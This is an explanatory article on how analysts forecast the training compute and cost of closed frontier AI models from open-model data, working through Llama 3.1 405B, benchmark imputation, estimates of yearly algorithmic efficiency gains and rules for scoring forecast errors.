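# How forecasts of frontier training costs built on open-model efficiency data have fared

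## What is being forecast and why open models are used to forecast it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, usually a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. Developers train one by running a program on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The program passes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it predicts the next token well. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. In a forecast of frontier training costs, an analyst estimates how much compute or money a model will take to train and publishes the estimate before the model's release.

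Analysts count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The totals are so large that they are written in scientific notation, where 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights (the trained values of the parameters) of their leading models private, and usually also the size of the model, the quantity of training data and how long the chips ran. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 1e25 FLOP to train. Nineteen came from those three companies. Epoch AI labelled none of the nineteen "high-precision", and it gave no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some of the others, such as GPT-4o, it estimated training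 compute from test scores, a method called benchmark imputation.

Developers of closed models sometimes disclose how much compute they used. Inflection-2, for example, has a high-precision entry on the same list because its developer announced the number. But the largest companies rarely make such announcements, and the situation has not improved much since. In 2026, an analyst at Epoch AI wrote that he had no "great estimate" of the compute that each of the five best-resourced developers uses. For OpenAI, he started from the total electric power of its data centres, which the company had disclosed.

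Regulators, investors and forecasters of AI progress all want the missing numbers. Regulators want them because some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, attach duties to models above a compute threshold. Investors have to judge whether a model can earn back what it cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues argued in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) that developers will struggle to raise the capital for ever larger runs unless investors believe the returns justify them. Forecasters use the numbers as inputs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of rapid AI development, projects how a leading company will divide its chips among training, experiments and serving customers, and these projections depend on an assumption about how much useful arithmetic a chip delivers.

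Unlike closed models, many open models come with enough published information to calculate their training compute. Anyone can count the parameters once a developer publishes the weights, and many developers also release a technical paper giving the number of training tokens and the hardware. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes a table of compute figures for 15 models, each calculated from only the parameter and token counts.

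Openness is a matter of degree, however. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on what their developers release, faults Meta's Llama 3.1 for its bespoke licence and for a lack of information about its training data. The lack of data information would severely hinder anyone trying to reproduce the model, but it hardly affects a compute estimate, which depends on the number of training tokens and not their content.

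### Which compute, and which cost

Two estimates of "what GPT-4 cost" can differ by a factor of twenty without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

The narrowest quantity is the compute of the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, including the smaller trial runs that developers call derisking runs. R&D compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models, including unreleased ones. The gap between the two depends on what the analyst counts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the total compute for developing one model is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, based on evidence from GPT-3, two open models of similar size (OPT-175B and BLOOM) and Meta's infrastructure.

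Across a whole company the ratio can be much larger. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, roughly 10%, went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for work such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. These figures rest on press reports. In another analysis, Epoch AI listed $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for the amortisation of research compute in the same year, and called the numbers quite uncertain. Even if the total were off by a billion dollars, final runs would still have taken a small share.

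The dollar cost of a training run is also ambiguous. Cloud cost is the number of chip-hours times the hourly price of renting the chip. Amortised cost is the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, which leaves it worth about 72% of its price after a year. They found that cloud cost was about twice as high as amortised cost on average, and they regard cloud cost as an overestimate for developers that own their chips or rent them on private terms. The up-front price of the hardware is a third measure. For GPT-4, they estimated that the chips, servers and network cost $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost of the run was $40 million.

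The right price to use depends on the company. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned little AI hardware in 2024, so rental prices describe its spending that year fairly well. They do not describe Google's spending well, because Google designs its own chips.

The last term is utilisation, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defines as achieved FLOP divided by the theoretical maximum. No training run reaches the peak speed that a chip's maker publishes, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's methods page, *Estimation*, gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large runs spread over many chips.

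### Llama 3.1 405B from start to finish

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, remains the most convenient model for seeing all these quantities together, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports its parameter count, its token count, the chips used and the speed at which they ran. The model also performed close enough to the best closed models of its day to be a useful comparison. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 88.6% in one standard setting, against 88.7% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

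The compute follows from a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model reads the token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP.

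For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8e25 FLOP, matching the figure Meta reports. The rule leaves out some of the computation in the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a passage to one another and do more arithmetic per token as the passage gets longer. In a benchmark with sequences of 8,192 tokens, NVIDIA lists 2.17e16 FLOP per training sequence for this model, or about 2.65e12 FLOP per token. That is 9% more than the 2.43e12 the rule gives, a trivial error compared with the uncertainty about any closed model.

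A more serious mistake in applying the formula is to count inactive parameters. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many other models are mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count in the formula. Trinity Large, one of the models in *ÜberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones. For 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times too high.

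The chip-hours come from Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that in spite of its title covers all three sizes of the model. Meta lists 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip for the 405B version. (The 39.3 million hours that also appear in the card are the total for all three sizes.) Meta used up to about 16,000 H100s, so the hours correspond to some 78 days of the full cluster. Dividing the compute by the time gives the speed:

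3.8e25 FLOP ÷ (30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4e14 FLOP per second per chip

NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta used. The run therefore achieved about 35% of peak.

Meta's team, though, reports 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip and a utilisation of 41% for the main stage. Both this figure and the lower average can be right, since Meta's describes the cluster while it was working. Over one 54-day period, the team counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned and most of those due to faulty hardware. More than 90% of the elapsed time still went to useful training, and taking 90% of Meta's figure gives an average of 360 trillion. The small remaining gap may come from work that the 15.6 trillion tokens leave out. Meta trained on about 800 billion more tokens to teach the model to handle long documents, and the paper's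 wording suggests that these were additional to the 15.6 trillion. Several rounds of post-training then shaped the model into an assistant, and it is unclear from the model card whether the 30.84 million hours include them.

For converting chip-hours into FLOP, the 35% is the better figure, because a company pays for a chip when it stands idle too.

At an assumed round rental price of $2 an hour, the 30.84 million hours cost about $62 million. Meta trained on its own cluster, so this is what a tenant would have paid, not what Meta paid. The depreciation method illustrates the difference without using a price. The run took about 3,500 chip-years, and at the rate Cottier and colleagues use, a chip loses about 32% of its value in a year of work, so the run used up the value of about 1,100 new chips out of a cluster of 16,000.

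### The conversion and its limits

Analysts apply the achieved speed, 3.4e14 FLOP per second per H100, to closed models. When a press report, a filing or an executive's remark reveals a closed developer's chips, cluster or budget, they use the speed to convert that information into FLOP. They also use it to convert a guess about compute into a price. All later conversions between FLOP, chip-hours and dollars use this speed and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

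| Training compute | H100-hours | Cloud cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 8.2 million | $16 million |
| 3.8e25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 31 million | $62 million |
| 1e26 FLOP | 82 million | $163 million |
| 1e27 FLOP | 817 million | $1.6 billion |

Other analysts assume slightly different speeds, such as the 40% of peak in AI 2027, which yields about 16% more FLOP from the same chip-hours. Across the 30 to 50% range that Epoch AI considers typical, a run of 1e26 FLOP takes 56 million to 94 million H100-hours and costs $112 million to $187 million. An error smaller than that spread does not show that a forecast was wrong.

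The number format is a more serious concern. The H100's peak in FP8, an 8-bit format, is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice the BF16 figure. A company that trains successfully in FP8 could get up to twice the compute for the same hours and money, and outsiders would not necessarily know. Newer chips raise the same difficulty, since each has its own peak and price. H100-hours are best read as a common unit, since the company may have used different hardware.

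### Two ways to be wrong

To use this arithmetic to forecast a closed model that does not exist yet, an analyst must also estimate how much compute a given level of capability needs and how much the company will choose to spend. Open models help with the first estimate. Meta's team trained small models with no more than 1e22 FLOP each, fitted curves to the results, and extrapolated them almost four thousandfold in compute to the flagship. The predicted score on the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, was only slightly below the flagship's actual score.

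That success involved one developer using one recipe. The relation is looser between developers, and recipes improve. Llama 3's new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for its predecessor, so the model processes about a quarter more text for the same compute. A closed developer may have a dozen unpublished improvements of this kind, in which case a forecast based on open models will overstate the compute the developer needs.

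Spending, by contrast, is a decision. Meta used its scaling curves to work out how best to use 3.8e25 FLOP, but the budget was an input to that calculation. The answer was about 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta built. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and the company will decide how much of that goes into any one final run. If a better method halves the compute a capability needs, a developer can halve its bill, train a better model at the old scale, or spend the savings on experiments. An analyst can therefore be right about the efficiency gain and still be wrong about the size of the run.

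## How a forecast is built from open-model data, step by step

An analyst who wants to forecast the compute of a closed model starts from open models whose compute is known and works towards the closed one in five steps:

1. Choose open reference models with known training compute.
2. Fit a curve that relates their compute to their test scores.
3. Estimate how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year.
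4. Use that yearly gain to project the compute to the expected release date.
5. Convert the compute into dollars.

A forecast needs all five steps, and the third adds the most uncertainty. Epoch AI's benchmark-based figures for closed models need only the first two, because those models are already on sale and have test scores.

### Choosing the reference models

Reference models should turn compute into performance about as efficiently as the closed model does. Choosing them takes judgement because the closed developer's methods are private, and a bad choice can make the forecast much less accurate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) splits the compute efficiency of language models into progress shared across the industry, an advantage specific to each company, and a remainder specific to each model. On mathematics tests, that remainder differs by a factor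 of 186 between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, possibly because some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

When Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the leading closed models of 2024, it first fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone. It then kept only reference models that scored at least as high for their compute as the curve predicts, because closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably more compute-efficient than Llama 3. If GPT-4o was also more efficient than the models that remained, the method overestimates its compute.

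A stricter choice is to use one model family from one developer. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, uses the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The essay treats efficiency as roughly constant over those months, but elsewhere it assumes that efficiency improves by a factor of 4 each year, or about 2.5 in eight months. The fitted curve may therefore partly reflect release date as well as scale.

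### Estimating compute from test scores

In benchmark imputation, Epoch AI collects scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) for the reference models and for the closed models. For each benchmark it fits a separate sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the reference models' scores as a function of their training compute. The shape suits the data because weak models all score near the level of guessing and strong models all score near the maximum. Extra compute raises the score steadily only in between. In its simplest form, the curve is

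score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ln C − m)))

where C is training compute, m is the value of ln C at which a model scores 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. To estimate a closed model's compute, the analyst solves the equation for C:

ln C = m + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Each benchmark yields one estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median over all the benchmarks available for the model.

The curve leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Part of their score comes from compute spent on answering, and the curve would wrongly attribute that part to training. This error would probably be large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

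The formula also shows why easy benchmarks give poor estimates. A rise in score from 50% to 55% raises ln C by 0.2/a, while a rise from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.75/a, almost four times as much. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o both scored just under 89% on MMLU. At that level, a small difference in score produces a large difference in estimated compute.

Harder benchmarks give better compute estimates, but the estimates are still sensitive to small differences in score. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 1e24 FLOP the score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a 5-point difference in score corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the score rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase, so 5 points correspond to a factor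 of 2. Differences in prompts and test set-up can change a score, which is one reason to take the median over many benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested the method with leave-one-out cross-validation. It refitted the curves without a model whose compute it knew, then estimated that model's compute from its scores. It did this for four models in turn, and once for the Llama 3 family as a whole. The last column of the table shows each estimate divided by the true value.

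| Held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest model | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle model | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

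On average, the estimates miss by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven are too high. The largest error is for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model, most likely because it was more efficient than the reference models. Estimates for a closed model with an efficiency advantage would also be too high.

The test is small, with seven estimates, and covers only open models, so it gives no direct evidence about closed developers. It is more reassuring about scale, because both estimates for Llama 3 405B, the largest model tested and the closest in size to the closed models of 2024, were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual value.

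Epoch AI's database gives a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way for training compute estimates labeled "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, whose hardware and training time it knows only from second-hand reports. It also warns against using imputed compute figures to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because those figures were estimated from the scores.

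A newer method fits the upper edge of the data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate the best score that models typically reach at each level of pre-training compute. They also use a sigmoid. The upper edge is arguably the better reference for a closed developer that is among the best in the field. It gives a lower compute estimate than a curve through the average model, because models on the edge need less compute for the same score.

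The same curves can predict scores from compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates that GPT-4's pre-training used 2.5e25 FLOP, based on three rough calculations that give between 2e25 and 3e25. It assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times as much and predicts its scores from the Llama 3 curves. The actual scores matched or beat the prediction. This comparison was made after GPT-4.5's release, but an analyst could have run the same calculation beforehand.

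### Measuring the yearly gain in efficiency

An imputed figure describes what a 2024 model needs to reach a given score. To project it forward, the analyst needs to know how quickly that requirement falls. Three widely discussed estimates of that rate differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

The oldest comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 that researchers had tested on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two collections of text used to measure how well a model predicts the next word. They started from a scaling law, a formula in which the prediction error falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow. They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date even when the actual values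 stay the same:

error = A / (effective N)^α + B / (effective D)^β

The growth rate that best fits the data is the rate of algorithmic progress. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The team found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

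This number became the standard one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives it as "2-6x per year", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools it with three other estimates. But it has limits for forecasting a 2025 or 2026 model. The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they miss all gains from post-training. The precision also depends on the choice of formula. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best gave a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months for the doubling time of efficiency, or growth of 1.6 to 256 times a year.

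In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published a higher estimate based on a broad measure of capability. They first combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

k measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b measures how good its algorithms are. To keep the two separate, k was estimated within families of models built with the same recipe, where only compute varies. Only Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b was calculated for every model. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),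 or about 6, each year.

Because k is in the exponent, a small change in it makes a large difference. If the rise in b stays at 0.297, a k of 0.20 gives 4.4 times a year and a k of 0.12 gives 12 times. The three families gave very different results, with 5 times a year from Llama, 4 from Llama 2 and 20 from Llama 3.1, and the authors could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Together with the statistical error, this spread gives their range of 1 to 50 times a year.

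The same paper's central figure also depends on other choices. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7 times a year, though this probably understates progress because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, whether or not they were the most capable, gives 9 times a year, and a simple regression on compute and release date gives 20.

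The third estimate is higher again. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Instead of fitting a formula for capability, it sets a series of score thresholds (5, 10, 15 and so on). For each threshold, it lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The median slope across thresholds is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average is 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

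The weighted average is fragile. The author chose the weights by judgement and gave none to the highest thresholds, which few models had reached. One threshold, a score of 45, has a slope of about 30,000 times a year, and without it the weighted average falls from 57 to about 25. The method also uses the lowest-compute model at each threshold, so an error that understates one model's compute can set the whole trend. An early version gave 200 times a year because of two wrong database entries. In the discussion under MIRI's post, a critic argued that slopes ranging from about 1 to many thousands were a sign of an unreliable method, though he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress.

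The author estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 20 a year overall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP, so the author predicted that some model would reach 65 with about 1.9e23 FLOP by 29 September 2026. The critic predicted 3e23 FLOP. The two forecasts are close, and both have now reached their deadline. The author expects the index's contents to change over time, so a fair scoring would use the 2025 version.

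| Estimate | What it measures | Models | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given skill at predicting text | 231 models, 2012–2023 | About 3 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025 | Training compute for a given capability over 38 benchmarks, at the frontier | 12 Llama models for k, frontier models since 2023 for b | About 6 (1 to 50) |
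| MIRI, December 2025 | Least compute yet used to match an earlier score | Models from 2023–2025 | 16 (median) to about 60 (weighted) |

In its post, MIRI calls the last kind of gain catch-up progress, as opposed to progress at the frontier. A developer catching up knows that the goal is reachable and can train on text written by the stronger model that got there first, while a developer at the frontier has no stronger public model to learn from. Forecasts of the next leading closed model should therefore use a frontier rate. The figures of 16 and 60 belong in forecasts of how cheaply someone will match an existing model.

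The distinction is less clear when a company trains a large model, keeps it private, and uses it to train the smaller one it sells. Ho, Denain and colleagues mention that OpenAI may have partly trained o3 this way, using GPT-4.5. The released model would then look cheap for its capability because the forecast leaves out the cost of the larger run.

Agreement between sources can mislead for the same reason. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a rate of about 3 times a year, using only open models to remove the effect of competition between sellers and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists this figure beside the 2024 estimate and a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "maybe ~4x/year". But *The Price of Progress* measures the price of running models, and a method that halves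 the cost of running a model may leave its training compute unchanged.

### Whether the gains come from algorithms, scale or data

Dividing a reference figure by 3 or 6 for each year assumes that the gain is available at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. They started from an extrapolation by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that better algorithms had improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain at small scale, and innovations known only from the literature added less than another tenfold.

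The team attributes this to two changes that become more valuable as runs get larger. The first is the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. On small runs, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 run (1.3e22 FLOP) gives a gain of 352 times. The second is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which adds a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Multiplied together with a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, these give a total of about 3,360 times. The two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

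Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an analyst who compares every new model with an old algorithm could mistake one innovation, whose advantage grows with compute, for a steady stream of new ones. In an extreme example from Gundlach and colleagues, each mixture-of-experts Transformer in a series is trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer, a growth rate of zero.

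Llama 3.1 405B is already a Transformer, and Meta used its own scaling curves to guide the split between parameters and tokens, so a successor cannot gain from those two innovations again. On this evidence, a projection that starts from this model and applies the historical rate of 3 times a year to the next generation assumes that developers will find new innovations of similar size.

The experiments are also limited by their small scale. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated the results about a million times beyond the smallest runs in the fit. A different LSTM setting might have narrowed the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before the gains from reasoning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were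 scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might find more that work at small scale. If so, past progress is a poor guide to how much a developer could gain when it chooses to train a smaller model.

Data may account for much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared open training recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and open datasets, from OpenWebText (2019, about 9 billion tokens) to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb (2025). Better data produced most of the gain, though they caution against concluding that work on the models mattered little.

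Many of these estimates depend on open models, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that part of the efficiency gain measured between such models is better preparation for the benchmarks. Comparing the benchmark scores of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Llama 2, for example, will show a large gain, but Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all close to what benchmarks test, while Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of this research, concludes that changing some common assumptions could shift an estimate by close to a factor of ten.

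The forecast also assumes that the rate stays constant. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the rate of capability growth roughly doubled around April 2024, and that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's growth, probably because of reasoning models. Recent evidence suggests that efficiency growth has been steadier. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, looked at public records for training small models quickly, including the nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 contests. Language models helped with some of the record-setting entries, but neither series showed a clear change in slope. Because these contests involve very small models, they are weak evidence about efficiency gains inside large laboratories.

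### Projecting to the release date

With a reference figure and a yearly gain, the projection is one line of arithmetic:

compute needed = reference compute ÷ (yearly gain)^(years)

The number of years can be a fraction. The table starts from the 3.8e25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B and uses the previous section's speed and price, which give a cost of $62 million for the original run.

| Yearly gain | After one year | Cloud cost | After two years | Cloud cost |
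|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3e25 | $21 million | 4.2e24 | $7 million |
| 6 times | 6.3e24 | $10 million | 1.1e24 | $1.7 million |
| 16 times | 2.4e24 | $4 million | 1.5e23 | $240,000 |
| 60 times | 6.3e23 | $1 million | 1.1e22 | $17,000 |

The projections that assume yearly gains of 3 and 16 times differ by a factor of 5 after one year and 28 after two. Any error in the yearly gain compounds, so a rate that is wrong by a factor of 2 makes the two-year projection wrong by a factor of 4. The average imputation error of 2.2 is modest by comparison.

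In the bottom row, a developer matches Llama 3.1 405B with about 1e22 FLOP, the size of the small trial runs Meta used to plan that model. That seems implausible, so a catch-up rate measured over months, on models chosen for their efficiency, probably cannot be extended over two years.

The figures above are for matching the reference model, but a new frontier model has to beat it. The formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues can be used to estimate how much compute that would take. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. Without better algorithms, keeping up would take e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times, as much compute each year. Dividing by the sixfold yearly gain from algorithms reduces that to about 4.5 times. A developer that started at Llama 3.1's level and kept pace with the frontier for a year would therefore need about 1.7e26 FLOP, 27 times the 6.3e24 it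 would need to match Llama 3.1 at the end of that year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, close to 4.5. This match is weaker support than it looks, because Ho, Denain and colleagues used the compute of those same frontier models to calculate b. If developers stopped increasing compute, the formula would predict slower progress, but it can't predict whether they will stop.

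### Converting to dollars

A forecast for a later release date must replace the hardware speed and price used to calculate the cost columns with assumptions for that date. If newer hardware delivers twice the compute per dollar, every cost in the table halves while the compute stays the same.

Epoch AI sometimes does this conversion in reverse. For French company Mistral's Mistral Large, it started from a known training cost, applied the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway, and arrived at 1.1e25 FLOP. Halving the assumed hourly price would double the estimate, because the same budget would buy twice as many chip-hours. The number format can matter even more. For MedBERT, a small medical model trained for one week on a single chip, Epoch AI notes that missing details about the arithmetic could change the estimate by a factor of 4, even though the chip and training time are known.

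## How to set the question and weigh the evidence before scoring

A published figure for a closed model's training, such as 1e26 FLOP or $160 million, may be a prediction, an inference about a model already on sale, or a reading from a trend line. Each needs a different test, and the number alone doesn't show which one applies. The scorer also has to match the figure's units to those of the outcome, choose a measure of error, and decide how far to trust the evidence for the outcome, which is often an estimate too.

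### Forecasts, after-release estimates and trend projections

Strictly, a forecast is a figure an analyst published before the model's release, without knowing its test scores, price or response speed.

An analyst who estimates a model's compute after release knows all these things. A good estimate shows that the analyst can measure compute from the outside, which is useful, but it is not evidence that anyone could have predicted that compute a year earlier.

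A trend projection extends a growth rate to a future date, for example by assuming that the compute of the largest runs will keep growing fivefold a year. It is a claim about the largest run in the world at that date. If one company releases a smaller model than the trend implies, the projection may still be right, because a competitor may have trained a larger one.

The publication date alone doesn't always settle which kind a figure is, because authors revise their work. The yearly gain in MIRI's paper on catch-up progress, for example, fell after the author corrected the data. Databases also change as new information comes out. A fair score uses the version that was current the day before the release.

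Very few dated forecasts for a named closed model are based on open-model data. Epoch AI's benchmark-based figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet use open models, but they came after release, as did the GPT-4.5 comparison in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* looks ahead, but it covers a company's whole stock of chips. The MIRI author's prediction about matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp starts from an open model and gives a date and a number, but any developer's model could fulfil it.

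One way around the shortage is to reconstruct a forecast by applying the method to only the data available at an earlier date. This helps to check the method, but the author of the reconstruction already knows roughly what the answer should be. Published yearly gains range from 3 to 60 times, so the author can easily find a rate that gives the right result. A reconstruction deserves some credit only if the author chose the reference models and the yearly gain for reasons unrelated to the model being predicted.

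Even a proper forecast of a named model includes a guess about which training run will get the name. OpenAI decides which run becomes "GPT-5", and it can choose a smaller model than outsiders expect. A forecaster could then be right about the company's largest run but wrong about GPT-5.

### Fixing the quantity and the date

The table uses the relations from the previous sections to show how large the error can be when a forecast and its evidence measure different quantities.

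| What the forecast gives | What the evidence gives | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | All compute for developing that model | 1.2 to 4 times |
| Final runs of released models | A company's R&D compute for the year (OpenAI, 2024) | About 10 times |
| Amortised cost | Cloud cost | About 2 times |
| Amortised cost | Purchase price of the hardware (GPT-4) | 20 times |
| Cost at this year's hardware prices | Cost at next year's | About 1.4 times |
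| Largest run at the release date | Largest run six months earlier | About 2.2 times |

The fifth row follows from Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate. The last row assumes that the largest runs grow fivefold a year, so half a year corresponds to growth by a factor of √5. A delay of this length is common enough to matter, because a developer may finish the main training run months before releasing the model. A trend fitted to release dates already includes the usual delay, but one fitted to the start dates of new clusters does not.

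For most purposes, the best quantity to score is the FLOP of the final training run. It doesn't depend on who owned the chips or what they cost, and open models provide it directly. If the evidence comes in dollars, the analyst has to convert it to FLOP. Assuming 50% utilisation instead of 30% changes the result by a factor of 1.7, so a miss smaller than that is not a clear miss.

Some forecasts have no single clear meaning. A forecast that the next generation "will cost a billion dollars" could refer to the final training run, the whole project or the cluster. The analyst can score each reading separately. If the forecast is right on one reading and wrong by a factor of 10 on another, it shouldn't be credited for the favourable one.

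### A rule for the size of an error

Suppose two analysts forecast the cloud cost of the same training run. Analyst A says $250 million and analyst B says $10 million. The cost later turns out to be $100 million.

| | Forecast | Error in dollars | Forecast ÷ outcome | log10 of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | $250 million | $150 million | 2.5 | +0.40 |
| Analyst B | $10 million | $90 million | 0.1 | −1.00 |

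B's error was smaller in dollars, but B was too low by a factor of 10, while A was too high by a factor of 2.5. Anyone who relied on B would have had a badly distorted picture of the industry. Measuring error in dollars favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than the outcome, while one that is too high can miss by any amount, so even a forecast of zero would have beaten A. Expressing the error as a percentage of the outcome doesn't fix this, since B's error would be 90% and A's 150%.

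The ratio of forecast to outcome avoids this, and its logarithm makes ratios easy to combine:

error = log10(forecast ÷ outcome)

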